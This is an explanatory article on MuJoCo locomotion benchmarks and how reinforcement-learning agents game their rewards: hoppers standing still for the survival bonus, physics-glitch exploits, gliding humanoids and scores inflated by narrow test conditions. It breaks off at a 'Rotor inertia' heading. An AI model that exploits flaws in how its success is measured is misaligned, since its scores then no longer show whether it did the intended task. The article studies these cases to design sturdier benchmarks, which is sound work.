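# Locomotion Benchmarks Built to Resist Simulator Exploitation

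## Gym locomotion tasks and the ways agents exploit them

Researchers use locomotion benchmarks to compare learning algorithms. A benchmark is a set of simulated bodies, each with a task, such as walking or running, and a rule for scoring it. A program called a physics engine computes how the bodies move when motors turn their joints and when they touch the ground. Most of the algorithms use reinforcement learning, which means they start with more or less random movements and adjust them by trial and error to raise their score. The method is appealing because nobody has to tell the algorithm how to walk, but for the same reason the score can rise in ways that have little to do with walking.

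At each time step, the simulation has a state, meaning the positions and velocities of all the body parts. The learning program, or agent, receives an observation of that state, and its policy (the rule it is learning, usually a neural network) turns the observation into an action, here a list of motor torques. The physics engine applies the torques, advances the simulation by a fraction of a second, and produces a new state and a number called the reward. An episode is a run of time steps from a starting pose to a finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Episodes end at a fixed limit, 1000 steps by default in the tasks below, or earlier through termination, a rule that usually applies when the body falls. Training increases the expected return (most algorithms count later rewards slightly less than early ones), so it does not optimize for anything the reward leaves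 out.

### The reward formulas

OpenAI released a collection of locomotion tasks in 2016 as part of Gym, a software library for reinforcement learning. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) called Gym's continuous-control tasks the de facto benchmark. The tasks run on the MuJoCo physics engine, and the Farama Foundation now maintains them under the name Gymnasium. Five of the simulated bodies matter here, and the aim for each is to travel forward. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with a front leg and a back leg. Hopper has one leg and Walker2d has two, and both also move in a plane. Ant is a four-legged body in three dimensions, and Humanoid is a rough human figure with arms.

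HalfCheetah has the simplest rule. In Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* the reward for each step is

r = Δx/Δt − 0.1‖a‖²

where Δx is the distance the body moved forward during the step, Δt is the length of the step and a is the list of six torque commands. Each command lies between −1 and 1, so the control cost can never exceed 0.6 a step. The velocity term has no such limit. A step lasts 0.05 seconds (the engine advances five times by 0.01 seconds under the same torques), which means that the return over an episode is simply twenty times the distance covered in metres, less the control cost. A cheetah averaging 10 metres per second covers 500 metres in the 50 simulated seconds and earns 10,000, minus at most 600. At 20 metres per second it would earn about twice that. There is no score at which the task is finished, and the only ceiling is the highest speed that the simulator permits,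 which is exactly the quantity that a flaw in the simulator might change. HalfCheetah also never terminates. A policy that tipped the body over and slid along on its back would earn as much as one that ran on its feet at the same speed and with the same effort.

Hopper can fall over, so its designers added a bonus for staying up. The rule in Farama Foundation's *Hopper* is

r = 1 + Δx/Δt − 0.001‖a‖²

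with the 1 payable on every step in which the body is "healthy": its height stays above 0.7 metres, its torso leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way, and none of its other readings runs off to an extreme value. Leaving that region ends the episode. Now consider a hopper that balances on the spot for all 1000 steps. It collects about 1000 points, over a quarter of the 3800 that the foundation lists as the task's reward threshold, without going anywhere. Compare a clumsy hopper that moves at 2 metres per second and falls after 200 steps. It earns 3 points a step, 600 in all. At that speed it would have to stay up for some 333 steps before hopping paid as well as standing. A good hopping gait beats both by a wide margin, so standing still is not the best available policy. It is a local optimum, a policy from which small changes mostly make the score worse, and training can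 get stuck there.

Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* uses the same formula as Hopper, with looser limits on posture. Ant also has a bonus of 1, and its formula subtracts both a control cost and a cost for hard contact with the ground, according to Farama Foundation. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* is the most lopsided case, with a bonus of 5 and a weight of 1.25 on forward velocity. The figure would have to run at 4 metres per second to earn as much from moving as from being upright.

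| Task | Default reward per step (v = forward velocity) | Step length | Episode ends early when | Return for standing still over 1000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | v − 0.1‖a‖² | 0.05 s | never | about 0 |
| Hopper | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | 0.008 s | height is 0.7 m or less, or lean reaches 0.2 rad | about 1000 |
| Walker2d | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | 0.008 s | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or lean passes 1 rad | about 1000 |
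| Humanoid | 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost | 0.015 s | torso height leaves 1.0–2.0 m | about 5000 |

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, chose different weights for close relatives of the same tasks, built on the same engine. Their humanoids received a bonus of 0.2 with a velocity weight of 1, so moving at only 0.2 metres per second added as much reward as standing did. Their two-legged walker received no bonus. They still reported that the locomotion tasks had apparent local optima early in training, in which agents stayed on the spot or dived slowly forward. They attributed these to the penalties for large torques and for falling. Changing the weights shifts the local optima, but it isn't obvious that any setting removes them.

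### Sims' law

Agents can also exploit errors in the simulated physics. Real motion is continuous, but a physics engine computes it in small time steps, each of which introduces an error. Shorter steps make the simulation more stable but take more computing time, so every benchmark compromises between stability and speed. Tassa and colleagues warn that simulated physics easily becomes unstable, mostly because of these errors, and that learning agents are good at finding and using the instabilities. They call this Sims' law, which holds that bugs that let energy leak "from non-conservation, or even round-off errors, will inevitably be discovered and exploited".

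They trace the wording to a 1994 paper by Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher who bred virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. He used artificial evolution, not reinforcement learning, but the law doesn't depend on the search method. For example, a foot might sink slightly into the ground during a step, and the engine might then push it out with slightly more energy than the fall put in. A person watching wouldn't notice, but an optimiser that tries millions of strides will tend to keep the ones that land this way because they go faster, and a reward like HalfCheetah's increases with speed. Round-off affects MuJoCo too. The Farama Foundation advises anyone who needs exact reproducibility to stay on one version of the engine, since changing the order of arithmetic operations slightly alters its behaviour. Still, the law is a generalisation from experience. "Inevitably" is a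 strong word, because nobody has measured how often agents exploit such errors and not every tiny error helps them.

### Four kinds of undeserved score

Sims' law covers one way agents can earn a score without doing the task properly. There are at least three more, which are worth distinguishing because a fix for one often doesn't prevent the others.

A physics exploit is behaviour that scores because the simulator computes motion or contact wrongly. This is the kind of exploit the law describes, but it is also the kind for which a well-documented case in the Gym walkers is hardest to find. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, includes the clearest MuJoCo example, which comes from a game of hide-and-seek. The hiding team learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that it passed through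 the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. The example shows that training could find errors in MuJoCo's contact computation, but not how often walking policies benefit from similar errors. Anyone who claims that high HalfCheetah scores come from broken physics would need to show it for the policy in question.

A model exploit is behaviour that scores because the simulated body has abilities its real counterpart lacks. The engine may compute everything correctly, since the fault lies in the description of the body. Hide-and-seek also provides an example. The seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter because the agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, which no legged robot can do. For locomotion, the nearest evidence concerns motor strength. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) describes experiments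 in which Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied the default torque limits of simulated characters by factors between 0.6 and 1.6. Stronger motors brought higher returns, and below a certain strength the characters failed to walk at all. Agents will therefore score higher on a benchmark with high torque limits, though Reda and colleagues add that such limits tend to produce unnatural movement.

It is hard to say whether Gym's default limits are already too generous. A half-cheetah has no real counterpart to compare it with, so there is no fact about which of its abilities are illegitimate. The bodies are also only rough designs. For several versions, one of Walker2d's feet had about twice the friction of the other, according to the Farama Foundation, which recorded the correction.

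Reward exploits are better documented. The behaviour in these cases is physically valid and scores well without doing the intended task, and the standing hopper is the textbook form. Reda and colleagues tested it directly on a two-legged walker much like Gym's, running in a different physics engine called Bullet. They trained policies with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 points per step, ran each experiment ten times, and then scored all the policies with the bonus taken out, so that only the rest of the reward counted. The default value of 1 did best by a clear margin. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward, because a basic gait was too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5 it balanced and never took a step. This is good evidence that the exploit is real and that its cause is the size of one number. It is also a reason not to treat the bonus as a plain mistake, given that learning failed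 without it. (Gym's Humanoid has a bonus of 5 too, but with a different body and different weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly.)

The same paper also reports a less expected result: standing still becomes easier to learn when the policy chooses target joint angles and a simple controller converts them into torques, because one constant set of angles will hold the pose. This control scheme made the exploit easier to find even though the reward formula was unchanged. The effect was strongest in Walker2d.

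The termination rule can matter just as much. Dharna and colleagues collected a case from Sumeet Batra and co-workers, who were searching for as many different humanoid gaits as possible and sorted them by how much of the time each foot spent on the ground. Batra's team removed the rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground almost all the time, since a walker has to step on something. The humanoid fell over and learned to propel itself along with its hips, torso and hands in the air, feet hardly touching the floor. Dharna and colleagues group this with exploits of bugs in the physics code, which seems wrong to me, or at least unsupported, because nothing in Batra's account suggests that the simulator miscalculated a force.

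 The height rule had been supplying part of the definition of walking, and without it a fast slide was as good as a stride.

An evaluation exploit is a good reported score that comes from how researchers select, normalise or test their results, whether or not they mean to mislead. Gym episodes begin from nearly the same pose each time (Hopper's starting position varies by only 0.005 either way), and researchers usually test a policy from the same narrow range of starts they trained it on. Reda and colleagues measured how much this inflates scores, again in Bullet. Their walker policy scored 2459 from its usual starts, 644 when they drew the starting joint angles from 30 per cent of each joint's range, and 199 when they drew them from half of the range.

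Wider starts are harder, but the walker lost most of its score mainly because it had trained on narrow ones. A walker trained on the 30 per cent range scored 2359 there. The half-cheetah's score also fell, from 2808 at its usual starts to 2118 across the full range of joint angles, but narrow training was not the cause, since a policy trained on that full range scored only 2002 there. Reda and colleagues' explanation is that this body is stable after a fall and soon settles into similar positions wherever it begins.

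### Ugly gaits that are not exploits

Many learned gaits look absurd, with flailing arms, a jerking torso or a dragging leg. The score is still legitimate if the engine computes the forces correctly, the body has plausible strength, the result holds up under fair testing and the motion does what the task asked. Tassa and colleagues openly accept running backwards or sideways as a solution for their own humanoid.

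The hard part of identifying an exploit is usually establishing what the task asked for. The Farama Foundation gives the goal of Humanoid as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over, so a figure that glides on its hips has failed. If the goal were to move forward by any means, the same motion would be legitimate. Appearance is also a poor guide, because a smooth, lifelike run could depend on motors that no manufacturer could build, and only checking the torques would reveal this.

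### The later benchmarks and their aims

Five later families of benchmarks and models each change some part of this arrangement. The DeepMind Control Suite offers tasks with a standard structure and interpretable rewards, which fall between 0 and 1 per step in nearly every task. MuJoCo Menagerie is a curated collection of models of actual robots, meant to be well made and usable without repair. MyoSuite replaces motors with simulated muscles to make the study of movement physiologically realistic. HumanoidBench contains a range of difficult whole-body tasks for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Legged training on GPUs (graphics processors) simulates thousands of robots at once to train walking policies quickly and move them onto hardware.

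Of these, the Control Suite is the one whose designers clearly treated exploitation as a problem in its own right. Tassa and colleagues warn that agents can exploit unstable physics and solve tasks by unintended "cheats". They revised each task until they judged its physics "stable and non-exploitable". The other four aim first for realism, difficulty or transfer to real robots. Where they close off an exploit, that may well be a side effect. The protection is no less useful, but one can't infer it from a benchmark's purpose.

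Fixing one part of a task also doesn't fix the others. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* shows how to load Menagerie's model of ANYmal, a real four-legged robot, into the old Ant task. The user adjusts the permitted torso height and the weight of the control cost. The simulated body is then much closer to a real robot's, but the agent still earns a bonus for every step it stays upright and an uncapped reward for forward speed.

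## Bounded rewards and task testing in the DeepMind Control Suite

When Tassa and colleagues designed the DeepMind Control Suite, they dropped the uncapped reward for speed and the flat bonus for survival. In nearly all of the suite's tasks, the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and every episode lasts 1000 steps, so the return can't exceed 1000. This makes learning curves easy to compare across tasks. It also limits what an agent can gain from a physics engine error to 1 point per step.

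### The tolerance function

The designers built most of these rewards from one function, called tolerance. It takes a measurement, such as the height of the head, and returns a number between 0 and 1 depending on how far the measurement is from a target range. HumanoidBench has since reused the function, and *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common* contains a version adapted for ManiSkill, an open-source robot simulator.

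The function has four settings. The bounds are the lower and upper ends of the target range, within which the result is exactly 1. Either end can be infinite, which suits a target like "at least 1.4 metres", or the two ends can be equal if only one value will do. The margin controls how quickly the result falls as the measurement moves outside the bounds. If the margin is 0, the result drops to 0 immediately outside them. The value at the margin, 0.1 by default, is the result when the measurement is exactly one margin outside the bounds. The sigmoid is the shape of the fall, which is a bell curve (gaussian) by default.

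Write d for the distance to the nearest bound divided by the margin, and w for the value at the margin. Outside the bounds, the three shapes that matter for the humanoid are

gaussian: w^(d²)

linear: max(0, 1 − (1 − w)d)

quadratic: max(0, 1 − (1 − w)d²)

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, which adapts the suite's humanoid tasks, scores head height, for example, with a lower bound of 1.4 metres, no upper bound, a margin of 0.35 metres and the default gaussian shape. A head at 1.5 metres scores 1. The score falls to 0.56 at 1.225 metres, which is half a margin below the bound, and to 0.1 at 1.05 metres. At 0.7 metres it is 0.0001, which is effectively zero, although a gaussian never quite reaches zero.

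With a margin of 0, the reward does not increase as an agent nears the target, and the agent may never reach the target by chance. A wide margin rewards progress towards the target, but it also gives partial credit for behaviour that is plainly wrong. The humanoid's reward term for an upright torso has a very wide margin. It depends on the vertical component of the torso's axis, which is 1 when the torso is upright, 0 when it is horizontal and −1 when it is upside down. The term is 1 down to a component of 0.9 (a lean of about 26 degrees) and then falls linearly to 0 at −1, so a humanoid lying flat still gets 0.53 for being upright.

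Designers usually want several things at once, so they need to combine reward terms. If each term lies between 0 and 1, their average and their product do too, whereas a sum of three terms can reach 3. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor.

### The cheetah at 50 metres per second

The suite's cheetah closely resembles Gym's HalfCheetah, but its reward has only one term:

r = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

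where v is the forward speed in metres per second. This is the tolerance function with a lower bound of 10, a margin of 10, a value of 0 at the margin and the linear shape.

If an agent found a flaw in the contact computation that threw its body forward at 50 metres per second for 20 steps, those steps would earn at most 20 of the 1000 points available in the Control Suite. Under Gym's velocity reward, they would earn 50 points each, or about 1000 in total before the small control cost. A cheetah running at only 1 metre per second earns about that much in Gym over all 1000 steps, so one such burst could roughly double its return.

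The burst still adds some reward in the Control Suite. A cheetah running at 1 metre per second earns 100 points an episode, and replacing 20 of its steps with glitched ones adds 18. In general, a glitch of n steps adds at most n(1 − v/10) points for a runner whose ordinary speed is v metres per second, up to 10. The 20-step glitch therefore adds 4 points at 8 metres per second, compared with 840 in Gym, and none at 10. In the Control Suite, the incentive to exploit the glitch shrinks as the agent gets better at running.

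The cap is far less useful against a flaw that lasts. If the engine miscalculated friction so that the cheetah could skate at a steady 10 metres per second, the agent would earn the full 1000. The cap works best against short, violent exploits because it limits how much the agent gains per step. It has no effect on a gentle error that repeats with every stride, which is the kind to expect from Sims' law.

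Large bursts of reward can also disrupt training. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes SimbaV2, a neural-network design for reinforcement learning that rescales rewards automatically. It divides rewards by a number that can grow with the highest running return seen so far, so one enormous reward from a glitch could make all later scaled rewards tiny. Capping rewards at 1 per step prevents a glitch from inflating that number in this way.

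Clipping the reward at zero creates a small loophole in the Control Suite, because backward motion earns 0 instead of a negative reward. A cheetah that spent half its time moving forward at 5 metres per second and half moving backward at the same speed would collect 250 points and end up where it started. Running steadily at 2.5 metres per second earns the same return. Proper running can earn up to four times as much, so the rocking motion is at most a local optimum. Gym's uncapped reward doesn't have this loophole because the return depends on net distance, so a cheetah that lurches forward and then slides back gains nothing.

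### Adding and multiplying terms for the humanoid

A speed reward alone would be a poor definition of walking for a humanoid, which could dive or slide. The suite's walking task therefore combines speed with posture and a mild preference for low effort. The ingredients are

- h, the head-height term described above
- u, the term for an upright torso
- m, the horizontal speed divided by the target speed and capped at 1, with a target of 1 metre per second for walking and 10 for running
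- c, the control term, which is (4 + q)/5, where q is the average of 1 − a² over all the motor commands a

The control term ranges only from 0.8 to 1 because the commands lie between −1 and 1. An agent that drives every motor at full strength in every step loses at most a fifth of its reward. The penalty discourages needless thrashing but does little about a body whose motors are too strong.

ManiSkill contains a version of the reward that simply multiplies everything, c·h·u·m. The released Control Suite code is slightly more lenient, in that it puts a floor under the speed factor:

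r = c·h·u·(1 + 5m)/6

A humanoid that stands still has m = 0 and earns one sixth of a point per step, or about 167 over an episode. The floor presumably exists to help learning. Under the plain product, a motionless humanoid earns nothing whether it is standing or lying down, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to move gets no reward for standing up. With the floor, it can learn to stand first and then learn to walk, which earns six times as much.

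To show how much multiplication matters, the table compares four ways of scoring the same behaviour on the walking task, with the control term set to 1 throughout. The average, which gives h, u and m equal weight, is hypothetical. The last column is the reward that ManiSkill uses for its walking task, which adds a constant.

| Behaviour over 1000 steps | Average of h, u and m | Plain product | Control Suite, with floor | ManiSkill's active task |
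|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 667 | 0 | 167 | 500 |
| Slides at 1 m/s, torso horizontal, head at 0.5 m | 509 | about 0 | about 0 | ends early if the torso is below 0.7 m |
| Walks forward at 0.5 m/s | 833 | 500 | 583 | 750 |
| Walks forward at 1 m/s | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Walks backward at 1 m/s | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 500 |

If the terms are averaged, standing still earns two thirds of a perfect score and the slide earns half. This is the same problem as the standing hopper in Gym, but with a bounded reward. Bounding a reward doesn't prevent exploits if the agent can collect most of the terms and ignore the one that matters. If the terms are multiplied, failure on any one of them lowers the whole reward. The slide then earns almost nothing, because a head height of 0.5 metres makes h less than one millionth. Batra's gliding humanoid would also earn almost nothing under the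 product if its head stayed that low, even though the episode would continue.

The floor weakens the protection in the running task, where m is only 0.1 at a walking pace of 1 metre per second. An agent earns 250 points for walking at that speed and 167 for standing, so walking earns 50% more, but the agent risks falling and losing the height term. The ratio is still better than in Gym's Humanoid, where the same walk adds only 25%.

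A product of reward terms can also contain an average. In its standing task, ManiSkill multiplies the posture terms by a term for not moving, which is averaged over the two horizontal directions. A humanoid that runs at 4 metres per second along one axis scores about 0 for that direction and 1 for the other, so it keeps half of its reward. If it ran diagonally at the same speed, it would keep about 1 per cent. I doubt this matters much in training, since standing is easier than running, but it shows that a formula can have a gap that isn't visible until someone puts numbers into it.

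A high score on a "Control Suite humanoid" in another simulator may have been earned with few of the suite's safeguards in place, as ManiSkill's active tasks show. The plain product of the reward terms is commented out, next to a note that the harder versions need more testing. The active walking task averages the product with a constant 1, ends the episode when the torso height leaves the range from 0.7 to 2 metres, and counts only speed in one fixed direction. The active running task does not use the tolerance function. Its reward is one tenth of Gym's Humanoid formula without the contact cost, which brings back the large survival bonus and the uncapped speed term. According to a comment in the code, ManiSkill also switches off all contacts in these versions except those between the feet and the floor, so a policy could exploit the fact that one thigh can pass through the other.

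### Fixed episodes and random starts

Every Control Suite episode runs for its full 1000 steps, which is 25 simulated seconds for the humanoid. An agent that falls has to get up or earn little for the rest of the episode. Because all episodes have the same length, an agent gains nothing from survival alone, and adding a constant to the reward at every step raises every policy's return by the same amount without changing their ranking. When a fall ends the episode, the same constant acts as a survival bonus, like the one in Gym. Lee and colleagues rescale rewards but don't shift them for a closely related reason: a shift can change the best policy in episodic tasks.

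Fixed-length episodes also block the opposite exploit. When most rewards are negative, for example because a designer has added heavy penalties for torque, an agent can do well by falling over immediately to end the episode. In the Control Suite, an agent can't end the episode early, and it would gain nothing by doing so because rewards are never negative.

A fixed time limit could in principle encourage a runner to throw itself forward in the last few steps, because the episode would end before it had to land. Tassa and colleagues avoid this by treating the tasks as having no end. The 1000 steps are only a window for measuring performance, and the learner is supposed to value the state at step 1000 as if the run continued. The humanoid's observations include joint angles, velocities and head height but no clock, so the policy can't depend on how many steps remain.

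The drawback is that a termination rule can be useful, as Batra's gliding humanoid showed. Without one, the reward alone has to define walking. The humanoid's reward includes posture, so the loss is small there. MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot* documents another re-implementation of these tasks, which nonetheless restores termination. Its episodes end if the head falls below 0.7 metres, the torso tilts too far, any joint velocity exceeds 200 (in radians or metres per second), or a reading stops being a valid number. MotrixLab also adds reward factors for heading, pelvis and foot height. The velocity limit targets physics exploits directly by ending the episode when the engine flings a body across the floor, though a threshold as high as 200 would only catch gross failures.

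Random starts address a different problem, the narrow range of starting poses that inflated the score of Reda and colleagues' walker. The Control Suite's humanoid begins with random joint angles and a random orientation, so a policy can't succeed by replaying one memorised sequence of torques and must cope with starting on the floor or falling. ManiSkill's unused hard version does the same, drawing each joint angle from its full range, while the active version starts the humanoid upright and varies each joint angle by at most 0.01 radians.

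A random starting pose can put a foot inside the ground. The contact solver (the part of the engine that computes forces between touching bodies) will then push the foot out, which may give the agent speed that its own actions didn't produce. To avoid this, before scoring starts, the suite's released code redraws the humanoid's pose until nothing is in contact and lets the cheetah's body settle for 200 simulation steps.

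Training and testing draw from the same distribution of starts, so none of this tests a policy outside the conditions it trained on. But the random starts make that distribution broad enough for a good score to be some evidence of recovery and balance.

### Learning agents as testers

Reward formulas can rule out some exploits mathematically, but they can't show that the physics is sound, so Tassa and colleagues tested the tasks with learning agents. People can't test these tasks by playing them, as they would a video game, because nobody can control a simulated humanoid by choosing 21 torques forty times a second. The team ran several kinds of agent on every task and kept revising the task until they were satisfied with the physics and at least one agent could solve it properly. Tasks that some agent solved went into the main benchmarking set, and unsolved tasks went into a separate collection.

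This seems to me the right kind of test, because learning agents are so good at finding such flaws. It also checks the engine, body and reward together. That matters because an error in the contact computation is harmless until some combination of body and reward lets an agent gain from exploiting it. Few benchmark designers have described a comparable test.

The testing is, however, fairly weak evidence that the tasks can't be exploited. A clean result shows only that the agents tested, with the amount of training they had, didn't find anything the designers recognised as a cheat. If any single training run had a 5 per cent chance of discovering a flaw, twenty independent runs would all miss it about 36 per cent of the time. Runs of similar algorithms also aren't really independent, since they tend to explore in similar ways and get stuck in similar places.

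The agents used to test the tasks were also from 2018, such as A3C and DDPG, standard algorithms at the time. Later agents learn far more from the same amount of experience, so they reach speeds and postures that the earlier agents may never have reached. This matters most for the hardest tasks, because if no agent could make a body run properly, nobody had tested the physics of that body at full speed. The suite has also added tasks since then, including the dog tasks, which are now among the hardest and use a body that wasn't in the 2018 collection.

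Tassa and colleagues describe the testing in a few sentences and don't list the cheats they found, the changes they made or the criteria they applied. A record showing, for instance, that agents found a dozen exploits in early versions and none in the last round would be much stronger evidence than the designers' statement that they were satisfied.

The result also applies only to a particular engine. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a framework for training robots in simulation, re-implements most of the suite's reinforcement-learning tasks in MJX, a version of MuJoCo that can run on graphics processors. ManiSkill's port uses a different simulator. The formulas may carry over unchanged, but the contact forces and rounding errors that physics exploits depend on do not. Anyone who moves a task to a new engine should repeat the testing, ideally with current agents.

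### Loopholes that remain

The cheetah's reward, like HalfCheetah's, has no posture term, so a cheetah sliding on its back at 10 metres per second would earn the full 1000 points. Whether that is a reward exploit or merely an ugly solution depends on whether the task is to run or to move forward quickly.

The humanoid's speed term uses the size of the horizontal velocity and ignores its direction, so running backward or sideways earns full reward. The humanoid's observations are relative to its body, so no compass direction is special. A user who wants a forward-facing gait has to add a term for it, as MotrixLab did with heading. The reward also has no term for the legs, so hopping on one foot is not penalized as long as the head is high enough, the torso is roughly upright and the speed is right.

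Because the reward is capped, two cheetahs that run at 10 and 15 metres per second get the same score, and so does one that a broken contact is propelling at 50. In Gym, anyone who saw a return of 50,000 would recognise that something had gone wrong, but in the Control Suite the same policy would score 1000 and look like a very good runner. The cap therefore reduces the incentive to exploit the physics but also removes one of the clues that it has happened. Recording the uncapped speed alongside the return would fix this with almost no extra work.

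Below the cap, the reward rises with speed as it does in Gym, but with a gentler slope and a limit on how much any single step can contribute. The humanoid's running target is 10 metres per second, about the average speed of a world-class 100-metre sprint, so most policies will spend their whole training below it.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent algorithms do so well on many of the suite's tasks that those tasks are now much less useful for comparing them, though headline averages obscure this. Lee and colleagues trained SimbaV2 on 57 tasks from the Gym family, the Control Suite, MyoSuite and HumanoidBench, with 1 million samples for each task. Its mean normalised return was 0.848, compared with 0.818 for its predecessor Simba, 0.807 for the BRO algorithm and 0.749 for TD-MPC2. These averages mix four benchmarks with different scoring rules. A mean of 0.848 could come from uniformly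 good performance, or from half the tasks at their ceiling and the rest at about 0.7.

The way researchers now use the suite is indirect evidence of saturation, the point at which good algorithms all score close to the maximum. Lee and colleagues chose seven of its tasks as a challenging subset for closer analysis, and all seven involve the dog or the humanoid rather than the cheetah, hopper or planar walker. *MuJoCo Playground* describes its versions of the suite's tasks as entry-level, meant to familiarise users with the software before they turn to models of real robots. One would expect saturation on a scale that stops at 1000.

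Withholding information from the agent can make the old tasks difficult again. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, trained agents that see only the last three camera frames, at 84 by 84 pixels, on 29 tasks from the Control Suite and two manipulation benchmarks. Their design matched or beat earlier methods with a single group of settings. *V-Simba* also emphasizes efficiency. Its model has 5.0 million parameters, compared with 7.2 million for DrQ-v2, a standard method, and training for a million Control Suite steps took 4.8 hours instead of 5.4. Working from images makes learning harder, but the rewards are the same, so any loopholes in them remain.

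These averages also don't describe how the bodies moved. Few odd gaits from the suite are well documented, apart from backward and sideways running. Perhaps the 2018 testing caught the worst cases, or perhaps researchers who report learning curves rarely look at the gaits behind them. The return is little help in deciding between these explanations, because a cheetah with 500 points may have run at 5 metres per second throughout, or at 10 for half the episode before landing on its back. Only a separate success criterion or a video would show which it did.

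## Realistic robot models in MuJoCo Menagerie

A capped reward reduces what an agent can gain from an implausibly strong body, but leaves the body's strength unchanged. A more direct remedy is to simulate a real robot, with its masses, joint ranges and motor limits. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo Menagerie* provides such models for four-legged and humanoid robots, arms, hands and drones.

Menagerie contains no tasks, rewards or scores. Each robot has a folder with a model file, the 3D shapes it refers to, a licence, and a README listing the steps used to produce the model. The model file describes only the robot, and a second file adds a floor and a light. Anyone who wants a benchmark has to write the task, so Menagerie can help against model exploits and, to some extent, physics exploits, but not against reward exploits.

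### Quality grades

The maintainers warn that MuJoCo has so many modelling options that it is easy to build a model that behaves incorrectly. They aim to make every model as faithful as possible to the real system, but they admit that many fall short, and they grade each one. The table shows the grades of the legged robots in an earlier version of the repository. Contributors keep improving the models, so some grades may have changed.

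| Grade | Meaning | Legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | Values come from proper system identification | Robotis OP3 |
| A | Values are realistic but not properly identified | ANYmal B, Google Barkour v0 and vb |
| B | Stable, but some values are unrealistic | ANYmal C, Unitree A1, Go1, Go2, H1 and G1 |
| C | Conditionally stable, with significant room for improvement | Cassie |

System identification means recording how the real robot moves and adjusting the model's parameters until the simulated robot moves the same way. Only one of the 30 models in that version, the small humanoid OP3, had been tuned this way. System identification may become more common, since MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) lists a toolbox for it among the new features of February 2026.

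The grades are a useful but coarse guide to the risk of exploits. A grade of C suggests that the physics may break down under some conditions, which an agent could exploit. A grade of B means that the simulation is stable but some of the robot's properties are wrong, and an agent may be able to exploit those too. Users can't tell from the grade which values are unrealistic or whether they make the robot too strong or too weak. All the Unitree robots in the table, which are among the most popular for learned walking, have a B.

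### The parameters of a simulated robot

MotrixSim, a separate simulator, includes a model file for Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot. The file appears to be a copy of a Menagerie version simplified for fast simulation.

The file sets a mass and an inertia (resistance to turning) for each of 13 body parts. The masses add up to 15.2 kg, with each lower leg weighing 0.24 kg. Lighter legs swing faster for the same torque, so a model that understates their mass makes the robot look more agile than it is. The file also restricts the knee to a bend of between 48 and 156 degrees, so the simulated leg can't straighten fully and an agent can't lengthen its stride with a movement the real leg can't make.

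The motors are position-controlled, so the policy sets target angles. The torque at each joint is

τ = 50(u − q) − 0.5ω, limited to between −24 and 24 N m

where u is the target angle, q the current angle and ω the joint's speed. Position control doesn't make the robot weaker. A policy that wants full torque from a resting joint only has to set a target at least 0.48 radians (about 28 degrees) away. The range of permitted targets does, however, stop slightly short of the joint's own range. At the sideways hip joint the gap is 0.1 radians, so if the leg swings all the way to its stop, the motor pulls it back with at least 5 N m. This prevents the agent from holding a joint against its stop with the motor, where the engine would have to compute a large opposing force.

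Two other parameters describe resistance in the joint. Damping is a drag that grows with speed, and friction loss is a constant dry friction that a motor must overcome before the joint moves. The Go2 file has a damping of 2 N m per radian per second and no friction loss. The damping also usefully limits how fast the motor can drive an unloaded joint, because at 12 radians per second the drag is 24 N m, which cancels the motor's full torque. But the damping and the torque limit are each the same at every joint, and 2 is a round number, so both values look more like sensible choices than measurements.

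Simple shapes, such as a sphere for each foot, stand in for the visible body when the engine checks for contact.

Gym's HalfCheetah is a natural comparison because it weighs about the same. The right-hand column lists values from half_cheetah.xml, which is the task's default model file according to the Farama Foundation.

| Parameter | Go2 | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 15.2 kg | 14 kg |
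| Motorised joints | 12, in three dimensions | 6, in a plane |
| Torque limit | 24 N m at every joint | 30 to 120 N m, depending on the joint |
| Policy chooses | target angles | torques |
| Damping (N m per rad/s) | 2 | 1.5 to 6 |
| Friction loss | none | none |
| Armature (added rotor inertia) | 0.01 kg m² | 0.1 kg m² |
| Springs in the joints | none | in every joint |
| Explicit motor speed limit | none | none |
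| Physics time step | 0.004 s | 0.01 s |

The cheetah's strongest motor, at the back thigh, can produce 120 N m of torque, five times as much as any motor in the Go2. Even if each of the cheetah's motors is counted as two, because its two legs stand in for four, each would produce 60 N m, two and a half times the Go2's limit. With a damping of 6 at that joint, and ignoring the spring, the motor can deliver at most 600 watts after damping losses, at 10 radians per second. The same calculation gives 72 watts for a Go2 joint. The cheetah's springs can also store energy when it lands and return it at take-off, which is physically legitimate but has no equivalent in the Go2's joints.

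Not every difference favours the cheetah. Its armature is ten times larger, which makes its joints sluggish.

Gym's Humanoid is harder to judge, partly because its documentation is easy to misread. The Farama Foundation's table gives each action as a torque between −0.4 and 0.4 N m, but the model multiplies the action by a gear factor. Gym's *Humanoid V1*, an older page about the same body, lists factors of 300 for swinging the thigh forwards and backwards, 200 for the knee and 25 for the arm joints, so the actual limits are 120, 80 and 10 N m. mjlab is a framework for training robots in MuJoCo, and its *Actuators* documentation includes an example configuration for a real humanoid, Unitree's G1, with limits of 88 N m at the hips and 139 N m at the knees. Gym's Humanoid has stronger hips than the G1 but weaker knees, so its torque limits alone don't show that it is too strong.

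### Rotor inertia

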